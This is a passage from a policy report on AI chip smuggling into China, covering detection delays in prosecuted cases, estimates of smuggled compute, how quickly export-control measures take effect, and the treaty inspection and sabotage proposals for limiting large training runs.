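| Operation Gatekeeper (guilty plea) | October 2024 | 4 (officials) | 7 | 14 | $160 million, including exports that officials prevented |
| Janford Realtor (alleged) | September 2023 | – | 16 | 26 | 400 A100s |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | October 2022 | – | 33 | 34 | At least 20 shipments |
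| Thai server orders (alleged) | October 2023 | 4 (the chip maker) | No shipment from the first order | – | 600 servers in the first order |

Public charges came after 14 to 34 months, with a median of 27.5. The last known shipment came after 7 to 33 months, with a median of 17.5. The first known suspicion came after 4 to 12 months, with a median of 4. Only three cases have a date for the first suspicion, and the 12-month figure depends on Blockport.

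The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. A conspiracy can begin long before any chips move. In the Janford case, the first export came 13 months after the alleged start. Measured from the first export or sale, the median delay to public charges falls to about 20 months at most. For most purposes this shorter figure is fairer to the enforcers, because the detection delay matters from the first purchase onwards.

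Who had the suspicion also matters. In Operation Gatekeeper, the government suspected smuggling and could seize goods and make arrests. In the Thai case, a manufacturer had the suspicion and could refuse to supply the chips, but it had no power over the buyer. In the Supermicro case, a compliance team had the suspicion, but its superiors allegedly overruled it. The first government check with a public date in that case came 26 months after the start. Officials must have become suspicious before they arranged that check, so their true delay was shorter, perhaps by several months.

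Officials can know about a case before the public does. After the press reported in mid-2026 on a Taiwanese investigation relating to Supermicro products, the company said in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that it had already been giving the authorities information. Taiwan has also indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

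The delays suggest that enforcement is not effective at preventing a training run, although Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" after the Supermicro charges, according to AP. A fast illicit buyer could collect 10,000 H100e and finish a 100-day run in about five months, and a slow one could do so in about 11 months. A suspicion after four months could come in time, but the first suspicion did not end the attempts in any of the three dated cases. Supermicro resumed its shipments, Hsu's group continued for another three months, and the buyer in the Thai case allegedly placed a new order. A charge after 27.5 months would come long after either buyer could have finished the run.

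The comparison is less one-sided for 100,000 H100e. Assembling that many and running them for 100 days takes about 11 months for a fast buyer and almost three years for a slow one. If public charges came after the median delay, the slow buyer would therefore not have finished, and the supply might well stop before the charges.

### Why these figures can mislead

The table can include only exposed schemes, so it makes detection look faster than it is. A smuggler who started in 2023 and remains undetected has already operated longer than any defendant in the table, but is not counted in the median.

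The average delay in known cases can be much shorter than the true average, because the slow cases are still hidden. Suppose that new schemes started at a steady rate over the four years after October 2022, and that enforcers had the same chance of exposing each one every month, with exposure taking 36 months on average. By the end of the four years, they would have exposed about 45% of the schemes, with an average delay of only about 13 months.

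The bias also makes it difficult to say whether enforcement is improving. All four sets of charges became public between August 2025 and March 2026, so a later start almost guaranteed a shorter delay. Operation Gatekeeper, which started last, has the shortest delay to public charges, and ALX, which started first, has the longest. Any scheme that began in late 2024 and takes three years to expose is not yet in the record.

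The observed delays are too long to fit the example above. Even if exposure took an extremely long time on average, a constant monthly chance would give a mean delay of no more than 16 months among the exposed cases, but the four in the table average about 26. This is probably because the chance was not constant. Prosecutors won their first conviction in late 2025, after the Trump administration had promised a crackdown, and several cases that had been running for years were exposed at around the same time. If that effort continues, future delays may really be shorter, but confirming this will take a few more years.

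The exposed cases are also unlikely to be typical of the hidden ones. Most of the defendants lived in the United States, used American companies or lied to American suppliers, which gave investigators people to arrest and records to seize. A network that buys chips from a reseller abroad and keeps its staff and bank accounts outside American reach may take longer to find. Prosecutors might never charge its members, even after identifying them.

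Charging dates have the opposite fault, because they can make enforcement look slower than it was. An officer can hold a suspicious shipment the same day, but prosecutors need evidence that will persuade a jury. Public charges came ten months after the last known shipment in the Supermicro and Janford cases, seven months after it in Operation Gatekeeper and one month after it in the ALX case. Treating the unsealing of Hsu's records as the date of detection would give 14 months, although officials needed four months to stop a shipment.

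The date of the last known shipment does not show when officials detected a scheme, since smugglers may stop for other reasons. Company-1's rush ended in mid-May 2025, when its buyers expected a new licence rule, and the Justice Department does not claim that any official had intervened by then. Company-1 may also have shipped more servers later, as the dummies in August and December allegedly stood in for machines that were already gone. The best measure would be the date BIS or the FBI first opened a file on each scheme, which the agencies could release after the trials.

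## How many chips get through

Known cases reveal only part of the trade, and nobody knows how many schemes are still hidden. Epoch AI's central estimate, based on the available evidence, is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. It depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling becomes public.

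### What the known cases add up to

Epoch AI began with a list of alleged diversions drawn from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Its 12 entries total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total.

Neither figure is a count of chips in China. The Supermicro figure covers everything Company-1 bought, but the diversions that prosecutors have put a value on account for only a fifth of it. The Megaspeed figure comes from chips that are unaccounted for. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has shown this publicly.

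Epoch AI therefore discounts both cases. It assumes that between half and all of Company-1's servers reached China, because the indictment alleges that most of them did. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips reached China. It also applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, with a central value of 80% accuracy.

Estimates of how many chips get through should allow for some that never arrive. In the Taiwanese case against nine people, only 74 of the 130 servers allegedly reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

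Taking the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100e, roughly half the alleged total. Epoch AI's published results imply slightly less, about 130,000. If only the $510 million worth of Supermicro servers arrived, and none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, the figure would be closer to 50,000.

### The detection rate

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling by dividing the known amount by a detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that has come to public attention. The central value for this rate is about 25%, which means that for every chip in a known case, three more got through unnoticed. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

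No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these crimes a closer comparison than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves some financial fraud. It also expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

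The argument about repeat offenders is convincing, and the Supermicro case illustrates it well. The comparison with tax evasion is weaker because tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they normally miss, and nobody has done the same for buyers of AI chips.

Epoch AI uses a wide range to reflect the uncertainty. Its report gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text, but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The table shows what different rates imply if about 130,000 H100e of known smuggling is real.

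| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e | Still hidden, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (lower bound) | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |
| 25% (central value) | 530,000 | 400,000 |
| 33% (as for corporate fraud) | 400,000 | 270,000 |
| 60% (upper bound in the footnote) | 220,000 | 90,000 |
| 80% (upper bound in the text) | 170,000 | 30,000 |

Using 10% instead of 80% changes the total implied by the same cases by a factor of eight, while moving both Supermicro and Megaspeed from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's ranges changes it by less than a factor of three.

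The true rate could be higher or lower than 25%. The rate measures compute rather than schemes, so it depends mostly on whether other schemes as large as Supermicro's are still hidden. Large schemes are probably easier to notice because they involve more people and money, which would push the rate up. But charges in the known cases came 14 to 34 months after the alleged start. At that pace, many schemes that began in 2025 would not have surfaced by April 2026, when Epoch AI published its estimate, even if investigators eventually find most of them.

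At least one large case has surfaced since then. Prosecutors announced the Earthmade arrest on 1 October 2026, and the alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Chips sold in those years were probably H100s or similar, which cost about $25,000 each in two of the cases on Epoch AI's list. At that price, $300 million would buy about 12,000 H100e, fewer than the 17,000 that Supermicro's prices suggest. Those 12,000 would add only about 4% to the list. The case confirms that the list was incomplete, but we can't use it to distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 60%.

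Officials may also know about more smuggling than the public does. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, but the press didn't report the investigation until October 2025. Anyone estimating the detection rate from public reports in the meantime would have counted Megaspeed's missing chips as undetected. The share of smuggling that the government detects matters more to whether enforcement can keep pace, and it must be at least as high as the share known publicly.

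### The estimate from the resale market

Epoch AI also estimated the trade from sales inside China. Reselling controlled chips is not illegal there, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then added chips that bypass the open market.

Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, a range it took from CNAS. It widens this to 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer reports that year counted sellers. The assumed sales per seller, also from CNAS, range from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allows for even larger sellers during the H20 ban between April and July 2025, such as the $400 million seller that the Financial Times found.

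Some buyers import chips themselves, without using a reseller that a journalist could find. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of chips pass through intermediaries and scales up its total to include the rest, which raises it by about a fifth. The 82% is another guess about what reporters can't see, but it affects the total much less than the detection rate does.

The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because the method multiplies the number of sellers by the sales per seller, and both are uncertain and could be high.

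### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI then combined the results by repeatedly drawing one value from each estimate and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite the extra weight on diversion. This is because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, so a high draw raises the average more than a low draw lowers it.

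Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either estimate, because the average is very low only if both draws are low. The narrower interval would be reasonable if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but the estimates share some sources and chips, and the Financial Times investigation may have covered servers from the Supermicro case. If Epoch AI had instead assumed that either estimate might be right on its own, the lower bound would have stayed at around 200,000.

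For the same reason, Epoch AI seems overconfident when it calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. Its diversion estimate alone leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on a detection rate. The $3.2 billion gap that Epoch AI found between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. Company-1 was reportedly in Thailand, so most of its servers probably took another route. Adding half of its purchases gives about 250,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, but the gap still makes the lowest totals in the table look unlikely. It does little to show whether the total is closer to 500,000 or a million.

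### Why the other estimates are weak confirmation

In an earlier estimate, published in June 2025, CNAS estimated that a median of about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them to China.

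CNAS had other evidence that pointed to a similar number. The online listings it found implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, if sellers described their stock accurately. The founder of a Chinese start-up had also estimated that the country had more than 100,000.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated the cumulative total at 452,000 H100e. The table compares the three estimates in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure. Brackets show 90% intervals.

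| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

These three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent because they share many of their inputs. ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024 and treated each chip as one H100e. Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers and sales in its resale model. All three relied on much the same press investigations. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical seller handles, the error would carry through to the other two estimates.

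The estimates are also highly sensitive to individual news stories. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. This suggests that the next large case could move the estimates by a similar amount.

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is still about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s, which are much faster than H100s. Its estimate of the number of chips is only 30% higher.

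### The monthly rate

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or 40,000 a month, three times the monthly average for 2024. The 90% interval is about 16,000 to 107,000 a month. ChinaTalk's estimate is equivalent to 26,000 a month.

The Financial Times found $1 billion worth of chips on sale over about three months in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100e, or around 15,000 a month. The newspaper didn't claim to have found everything, and it must have missed well over half of the flow if Epoch AI's central estimate is right.

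The uncertainty affects how large an illicit cluster one buyer could assemble. The fast buyer considered earlier needs 14,000 H100e a month, about a third of the central estimate. Getting that share seems possible with government support. At the low end of the interval, the same amount would be nearly 90% of all the compute smuggled into China, leaving little for other buyers.

### Shares of China's and the world's compute

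Smuggled chips made up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's, according to Epoch AI. The smuggled total of 660,000 H100e is more than the 550,000 that Epoch AI estimates xAI had in its two Memphis data centres at the time. It is also more than the roughly 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022.

Smuggled chips would make up a substantial share of the compute in China across the estimated range, from about a fifth at the lower bound of 290,000 H100e to more than half at the upper bound.

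The smuggled share also depends on whether chips rented abroad count as China's compute. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its smuggling estimate is 16% of that total, or 25% if rented chips are left out. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated China's compute from the work its AI companies need to run and also reached 2.8 million. This gives some support to the total but little to the smuggling estimate, because doubling that estimate would raise the total by only 16%, which is well within the error of either method.

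Nvidia gives a much lower figure for diversion. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed "less than one half of one percent". The figure leaves out everything that has not reached a court, which on Epoch AI's central assumptions is most of the trade. It may be accurate for the court cases. The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers and the chips in the Hao Global, Janford and ALX cases come to about 33,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025.

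### Estimates for 2026

There is no comparable estimate for 2026 yet. The Institute for Progress assumes smugglers will get 4% of the chips American companies planned to produce that year, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). With the same mix of chips as in 2025, this would be about 470,000 H100e, almost the same as the year before. If all the chips were B200s, it would be 690,000 H100e, or nearly 58,000 a month.

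Smuggling even 4% of American companies' output would make a large difference to China. The institute (IFP) estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. In that case, 4% of American companies' output would be at least 1.2 times China's gain. Smuggling that much would therefore more than double China's gain and reduce the American advantage to about 14 to one or less.

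The 4% figure is an assumption, and smuggling may not grow in line with production. Epoch AI points out that part of the increase in 2025 came from the H20 ban, which gave Chinese companies more reason to smuggle. In 2026 the US began allowing licensed sales of the H200, and investigators disrupted several large operations. Both could have reduced smuggling.

Smuggling would have to grow quickly just to keep its share of the world's compute. If quarterly sales of new capacity keep growing at the rate Epoch AI has found since 2024, the world will have roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would be 1.3% of that total, or 2.3% if smuggling continued for another year at 40,000 a month.

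In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate. According to Tom's Hardware, the firm said that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, and that the Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis tracks where chips go after production, so its method may depend less on known cases, but it has not published the calculation or said how it measures power.

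That last detail changes the result greatly. If the 1.5 gigawatts is the rated power of the chips alone, it represents 2.1 million H100e if they are all H200s and 3.75 million if they are all B200s, both well above Epoch AI's upper bound. If it also includes the rest of the servers and networking, as data centre figures usually do, the range is about 1 million to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's central estimate, extended to the end of October 2026 at 40,000 H100e a month, would be just under 1.1 million, so the two estimates could still be compatible.

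## What happens after a violation is found, and how long it takes

The United States cannot seize a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre, so smuggled chips keep running after American officials discover the smuggling. Officials can stop later shipments, punish the people and companies that moved the chips, or change the rules to close the route.

A cut-off therefore achieves much more if it comes early. Suppose *r* chips arrive each month until officials stop the supply. Over the next *s* months, the cut-off denies the violator *rs*²/2 chip-months of compute, but the violator can keep using the chips it already has. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100e a month, stopping the supply after three months prevents 64% of the compute that the violator would otherwise have used by a year after the cut-off. Stopping it after 12 months prevents only 25%, though this would rise to 75% if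 officials could also switch off the chips that had already arrived.

### Stopping shipments

The seller can usually act first, because it can turn a customer away without proving anything. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo within weeks of learning about the Huawei dies. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, about a month after investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Commerce had opened the investigation in 2024, at least four months before it asked for the records.

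Nvidia's ban was the fastest measure in this case, but it may not have stopped Megaspeed from buying chips. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who worked on export controls, says Megaspeed kept buying them after June 2025. He has also asked whether the ban covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. RedState is a partisan outlet, and the joint statement does not address either point.

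### Adding a company to the Entity List

A company on the Entity List needs a licence for anything US export controls cover, and BIS will usually refuse it. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025, about three months after the press reported on the Huawei dies. Listing Megaspeed took much longer. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that BIS listed the company on 23 November 2026. That was 17 months after American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive.

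Legal procedure explains little of this delay. The listing took effect as soon as BIS released the text for public inspection, before its formal publication on 25 November, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, but that Commerce had "the pen".

Before it listed Megaspeed, BIS had not listed any company since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. BIS listed Megaspeed about two weeks after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive made the company a political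 embarrassment. The Sophgo case suggests that BIS can list a company within a few months when the government wants it to.

Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. When BIS listed Chinese companies over AI chips in the past, it used a designation that extends US controls to more goods made abroad with American technology, but it did not use that designation for Megaspeed. McGuire argues that the listing therefore has almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing still matters because it adds a presumption of denial to the existing licence requirement.

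### Prosecutions and fines

According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the cases with known dates, they announced charges one to ten months after the last known shipment. Punishment takes longer. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker in the Supermicro case, will be sentenced 18 months after his arrest. Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but they usually come too late to interrupt the scheme being prosecuted.

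A criminal investigation can also complicate other measures. After the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case, it asked Commerce's agents to pause their work, according to a New York Times report cited by RedState. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the pause followed an intervention by Nvidia's lawyer. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. Singapore held the passport of Megaspeed's chief executive for eight months while it sought American help in tracing servers, but sources told RedState that Washington's cooperation was limited.

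Fines can take years. The software company Cadence, for example, settled in July 2025 over exports that had ended in 2021. The Commerce Department claims that penalties have increased eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration, but its joint statement with the Justice Department doesn't include the underlying figures.

### The foundry rule

BIS can close a route for every company at once by changing the rules. It published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) on 16 January, about three months after the press reported on the Huawei dies. The rule tells foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip. They can overcome this presumption, for example if BIS has approved the chip's designer. In its summary, BIS describes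 the rule as a response to public requests for clearer procedures, so the rule's connection to the Huawei dies is an inference from the timing and subject.

The rule applies before a suspicious customer receives any chips, but it could not recover the two million dies that Huawei already had. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Designers in some friendly countries, including Israel, now face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Broad rules work faster than investigations of individual companies, but they also affect many companies that have done nothing wrong.

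### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 changes were part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that restricted large rentals. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

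The requirement does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exception comes with monthly reporting duties, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

These licences could have been in place 18 months earlier if the Trump administration had not dropped the AI Diffusion Rule days before it was due to start in May 2025. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's central estimate of 40,000 H100e a month, 720,000 H100e reached China by all routes over those 18 months. Licences would have prevented only part of this, since smugglers could have lied on applications or used other countries. BIS was not solely responsible for the delay. It says the Treasury Department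 and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Companies had about four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule but three days for the 2026 rule. The alleged Supermicro smugglers used the last few weeks of those four months to rush servers out. The 2026 rule still left some companies time to act. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes that rule's 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way and its 90-day period for existing data centres to obtain a licence. A Chinese company already renting 10,000 H100e could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those 90 days, more than GPT-4's training took.

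BIS might be able to punish some past rentals. It now claims that its October 2023 rules already prohibited exporting chips to third countries to provide computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and BIS's earlier advice about remote access will not help its case.

### The delays compared

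Legislation can take even longer. BIS wrote its rule without the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed only the House at the time. The table gives the delay for each measure. The delays are counted from different starting points because officials rarely disclose when they first suspected a violation.

| Measure | Start and end | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stops supply | Nvidia and Megaspeed: records request, May 2025, to "no sell" list, June 2025 | About 1 month |
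| Entity List, fast | Sophgo: press report, October 2024, to listing, January 2025 | About 3 months |
| Entity List, slow | Megaspeed: visit, June 2025, to listing, November 2026 | 17 months |
| New rule, fast | Foundries: press report, October 2024, to publication, January 2025 | About 3 months |
| New rule, slower | A800 and H800 loophole: clear to officials, December 2022, to fix, October 2023 | 10 months |
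| New rule, slow | Five countries: old rule dropped, May 2025, to new rule, November 2026 | 18 months |
| Criminal charges | Supermicro: last known shipment, May 2025, to charges, March 2026 | 10 months |
| Fine | Cadence: last export, 2021, to settlement, July 2025 | About 4 years |

Most of these measures can only stop deliveries, so they must take effect before the last delivery, which comes much earlier than the end of the training run. A fast illicit buyer of 10,000 H100e has all its chips in about three weeks, and a slow one in two and a half months. If officials become suspicious after four months, as they did in Operation Gatekeeper, even an immediate cut-off is too late to stop either buyer. If they then take three months to respond, a fast buyer of 100,000 H100e has also just received all its chips, while a slow buyer has only 28,000.

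### Where the trade went next

Trade has shifted after several of these measures. As the US tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips rented them there instead. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* points out that the period without a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule also allowed more data centres to open in countries such as Singapore. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because companies were building data centres almost everywhere.

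Closing a lawful route has sometimes increased smuggling, as it did after the bans on the A800, H800 and H20, so allowing more legal sales could reduce it. HeadTopics reports that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If smuggling fell in 2026, it would be hard to tell whether enforcement or these licences were the cause.

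It is too early to know where trade will go after the November 2026 rule. India is a plausible candidate because it is not among the five countries and C4ADS has already documented shipments through it. BIS can add a country to the list without writing a whole new rule, so its next response could be faster.

### The response procedure in MIRI's draft agreement

An international agreement could give enforcers powers that BIS lacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100e. A technical body would run the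 system under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

In a declared data centre, the response could be almost immediate. The technical body could order a pause if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. If it could not verify what chips were doing, their owner would have to power them off. The draft also allows for chips that the council could disable remotely.

Cases involving an undeclared site would take longer. A state with a concern would notify the suspected state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to clarify the matter. If that failed, the first state could ask the council for help. A state with credible information could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council approved, the suspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours. During that time, others could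 watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both states would have to approve the inspectors, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

If the suspected state took all five days to answer and the council then approved an inspection at once, inspectors could enter on the sixth day. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100e would have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, twice the draft's limit, and 1,000 H100e would have reached only a fifth of the limit. But the draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, which 1,000 H100e could pass in three days.

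The council might never approve the inspection. Its decisions require consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. A veto under MIRI's draft would at least be suspicious, and the United States and China would each keep their own intelligence operations, but the suspected state could still keep inspectors out without breaking the agreement.

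Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that already has chips might break out quickly, leaving others little time to act. They considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They rejected this because they think strong verification and the political will to enforce it would be enough, and because keeping the chips would let people continue using existing AI.

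The draft allows a much faster response to a change in technology than BIS managed with the A800 loophole. If a new training method made the existing limits unsafe, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that would require the council's approval.

### How long the response to North Korea took

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a case where intelligence from other countries led the IAEA to demand a special inspection, the nuclear counterpart of a challenge inspection. North Korea had declared its nuclear material in May 1992, but its account of how much plutonium it had separated did not match what inspectors found. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN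 Security Council. China voted against the referral but could not block it, because the board decides by majority.

The procedure had taken less than two months from request to referral, but an effective response took much longer. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, but did not impose sanctions. A year later, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. In October 1994, 20 months after the IAEA had asked for the inspection, North Korea agreed in a deal with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. It kept whatever plutonium it had already separated.

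In 20 months, 10,000 H100e could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around 200 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Iran's case took even longer to reach the Security Council. An opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. In both cases, the long delays came from governments deciding what to do about evidence they already had.

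### Sabotage as a faster response

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a response that needs no agreement between governments. The paper argues that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project before it succeeds. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying on the project and secretly degrading its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from starting such projects.

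Sabotage could disable chips that are already installed, which export controls cannot do, and a state that had prepared an attack might need only days to carry it out. But sabotage would not shorten the detection delay, so it would help much less if inspectors checked yearly than if they checked monthly. It would also come too late if the violator had already copied a finished model elsewhere.

Attackers also need to be confident that they have the right target. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one that serves ordinary customers, and the country hosting it may not be the one behind the project. A mistaken attack would harm an innocent state, and even an attack on the right target might lead to retaliation, especially if the country attacked took it for the start of a wider war. A state that hurries its response has less time to rule out these mistakes.

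Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, so the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts the strategy. They think governments can reduce the danger by making clear in advance what would provoke each level of attack and by building data centres far from cities. They also expect that cyberattacks would usually make bombing unnecessary. They suggest greater transparency and inspections to help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. These measures would make mistaken attacks less likely, but the speed of sabotage would then depend on how quickly inspectors could establish what a data centre was doing.

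## Checking declared chips by inspection, sampling and location reports

Inspectors can work fastest when an owner has declared its chips, because they know where to go and have a list to check. They can count the chips, test a random sample, watch the building between visits, or have the chips report their location. A visit might happen once a year, while a chip could report every hour. But the faster methods depend on cameras, software and secret keys inside the owner's building, where the owner can try to tamper with them.

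### What inspectors do on a visit

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that BIS or accredited private auditors could introduce within about a year. Before a visit, the company sends its export licence, a plan of its server racks and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then count the chips on site and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory.

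Inspectors need a reliable list of the chips an owner has. BIS can get quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these show what a buyer has received over the years, not what it has now. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one category of approved data centre, and could require them from other owners. Even without a good list, an inspector may notice that a building is too small for all the chips its owner has bought.

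Serial numbers are easy to fake, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly showed. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to look for tampered labels, confirm that the equipment runs, and check the identity of the staff who show them around. The strongest test they mention is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors might use it only on some chips.

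### How many chips to test

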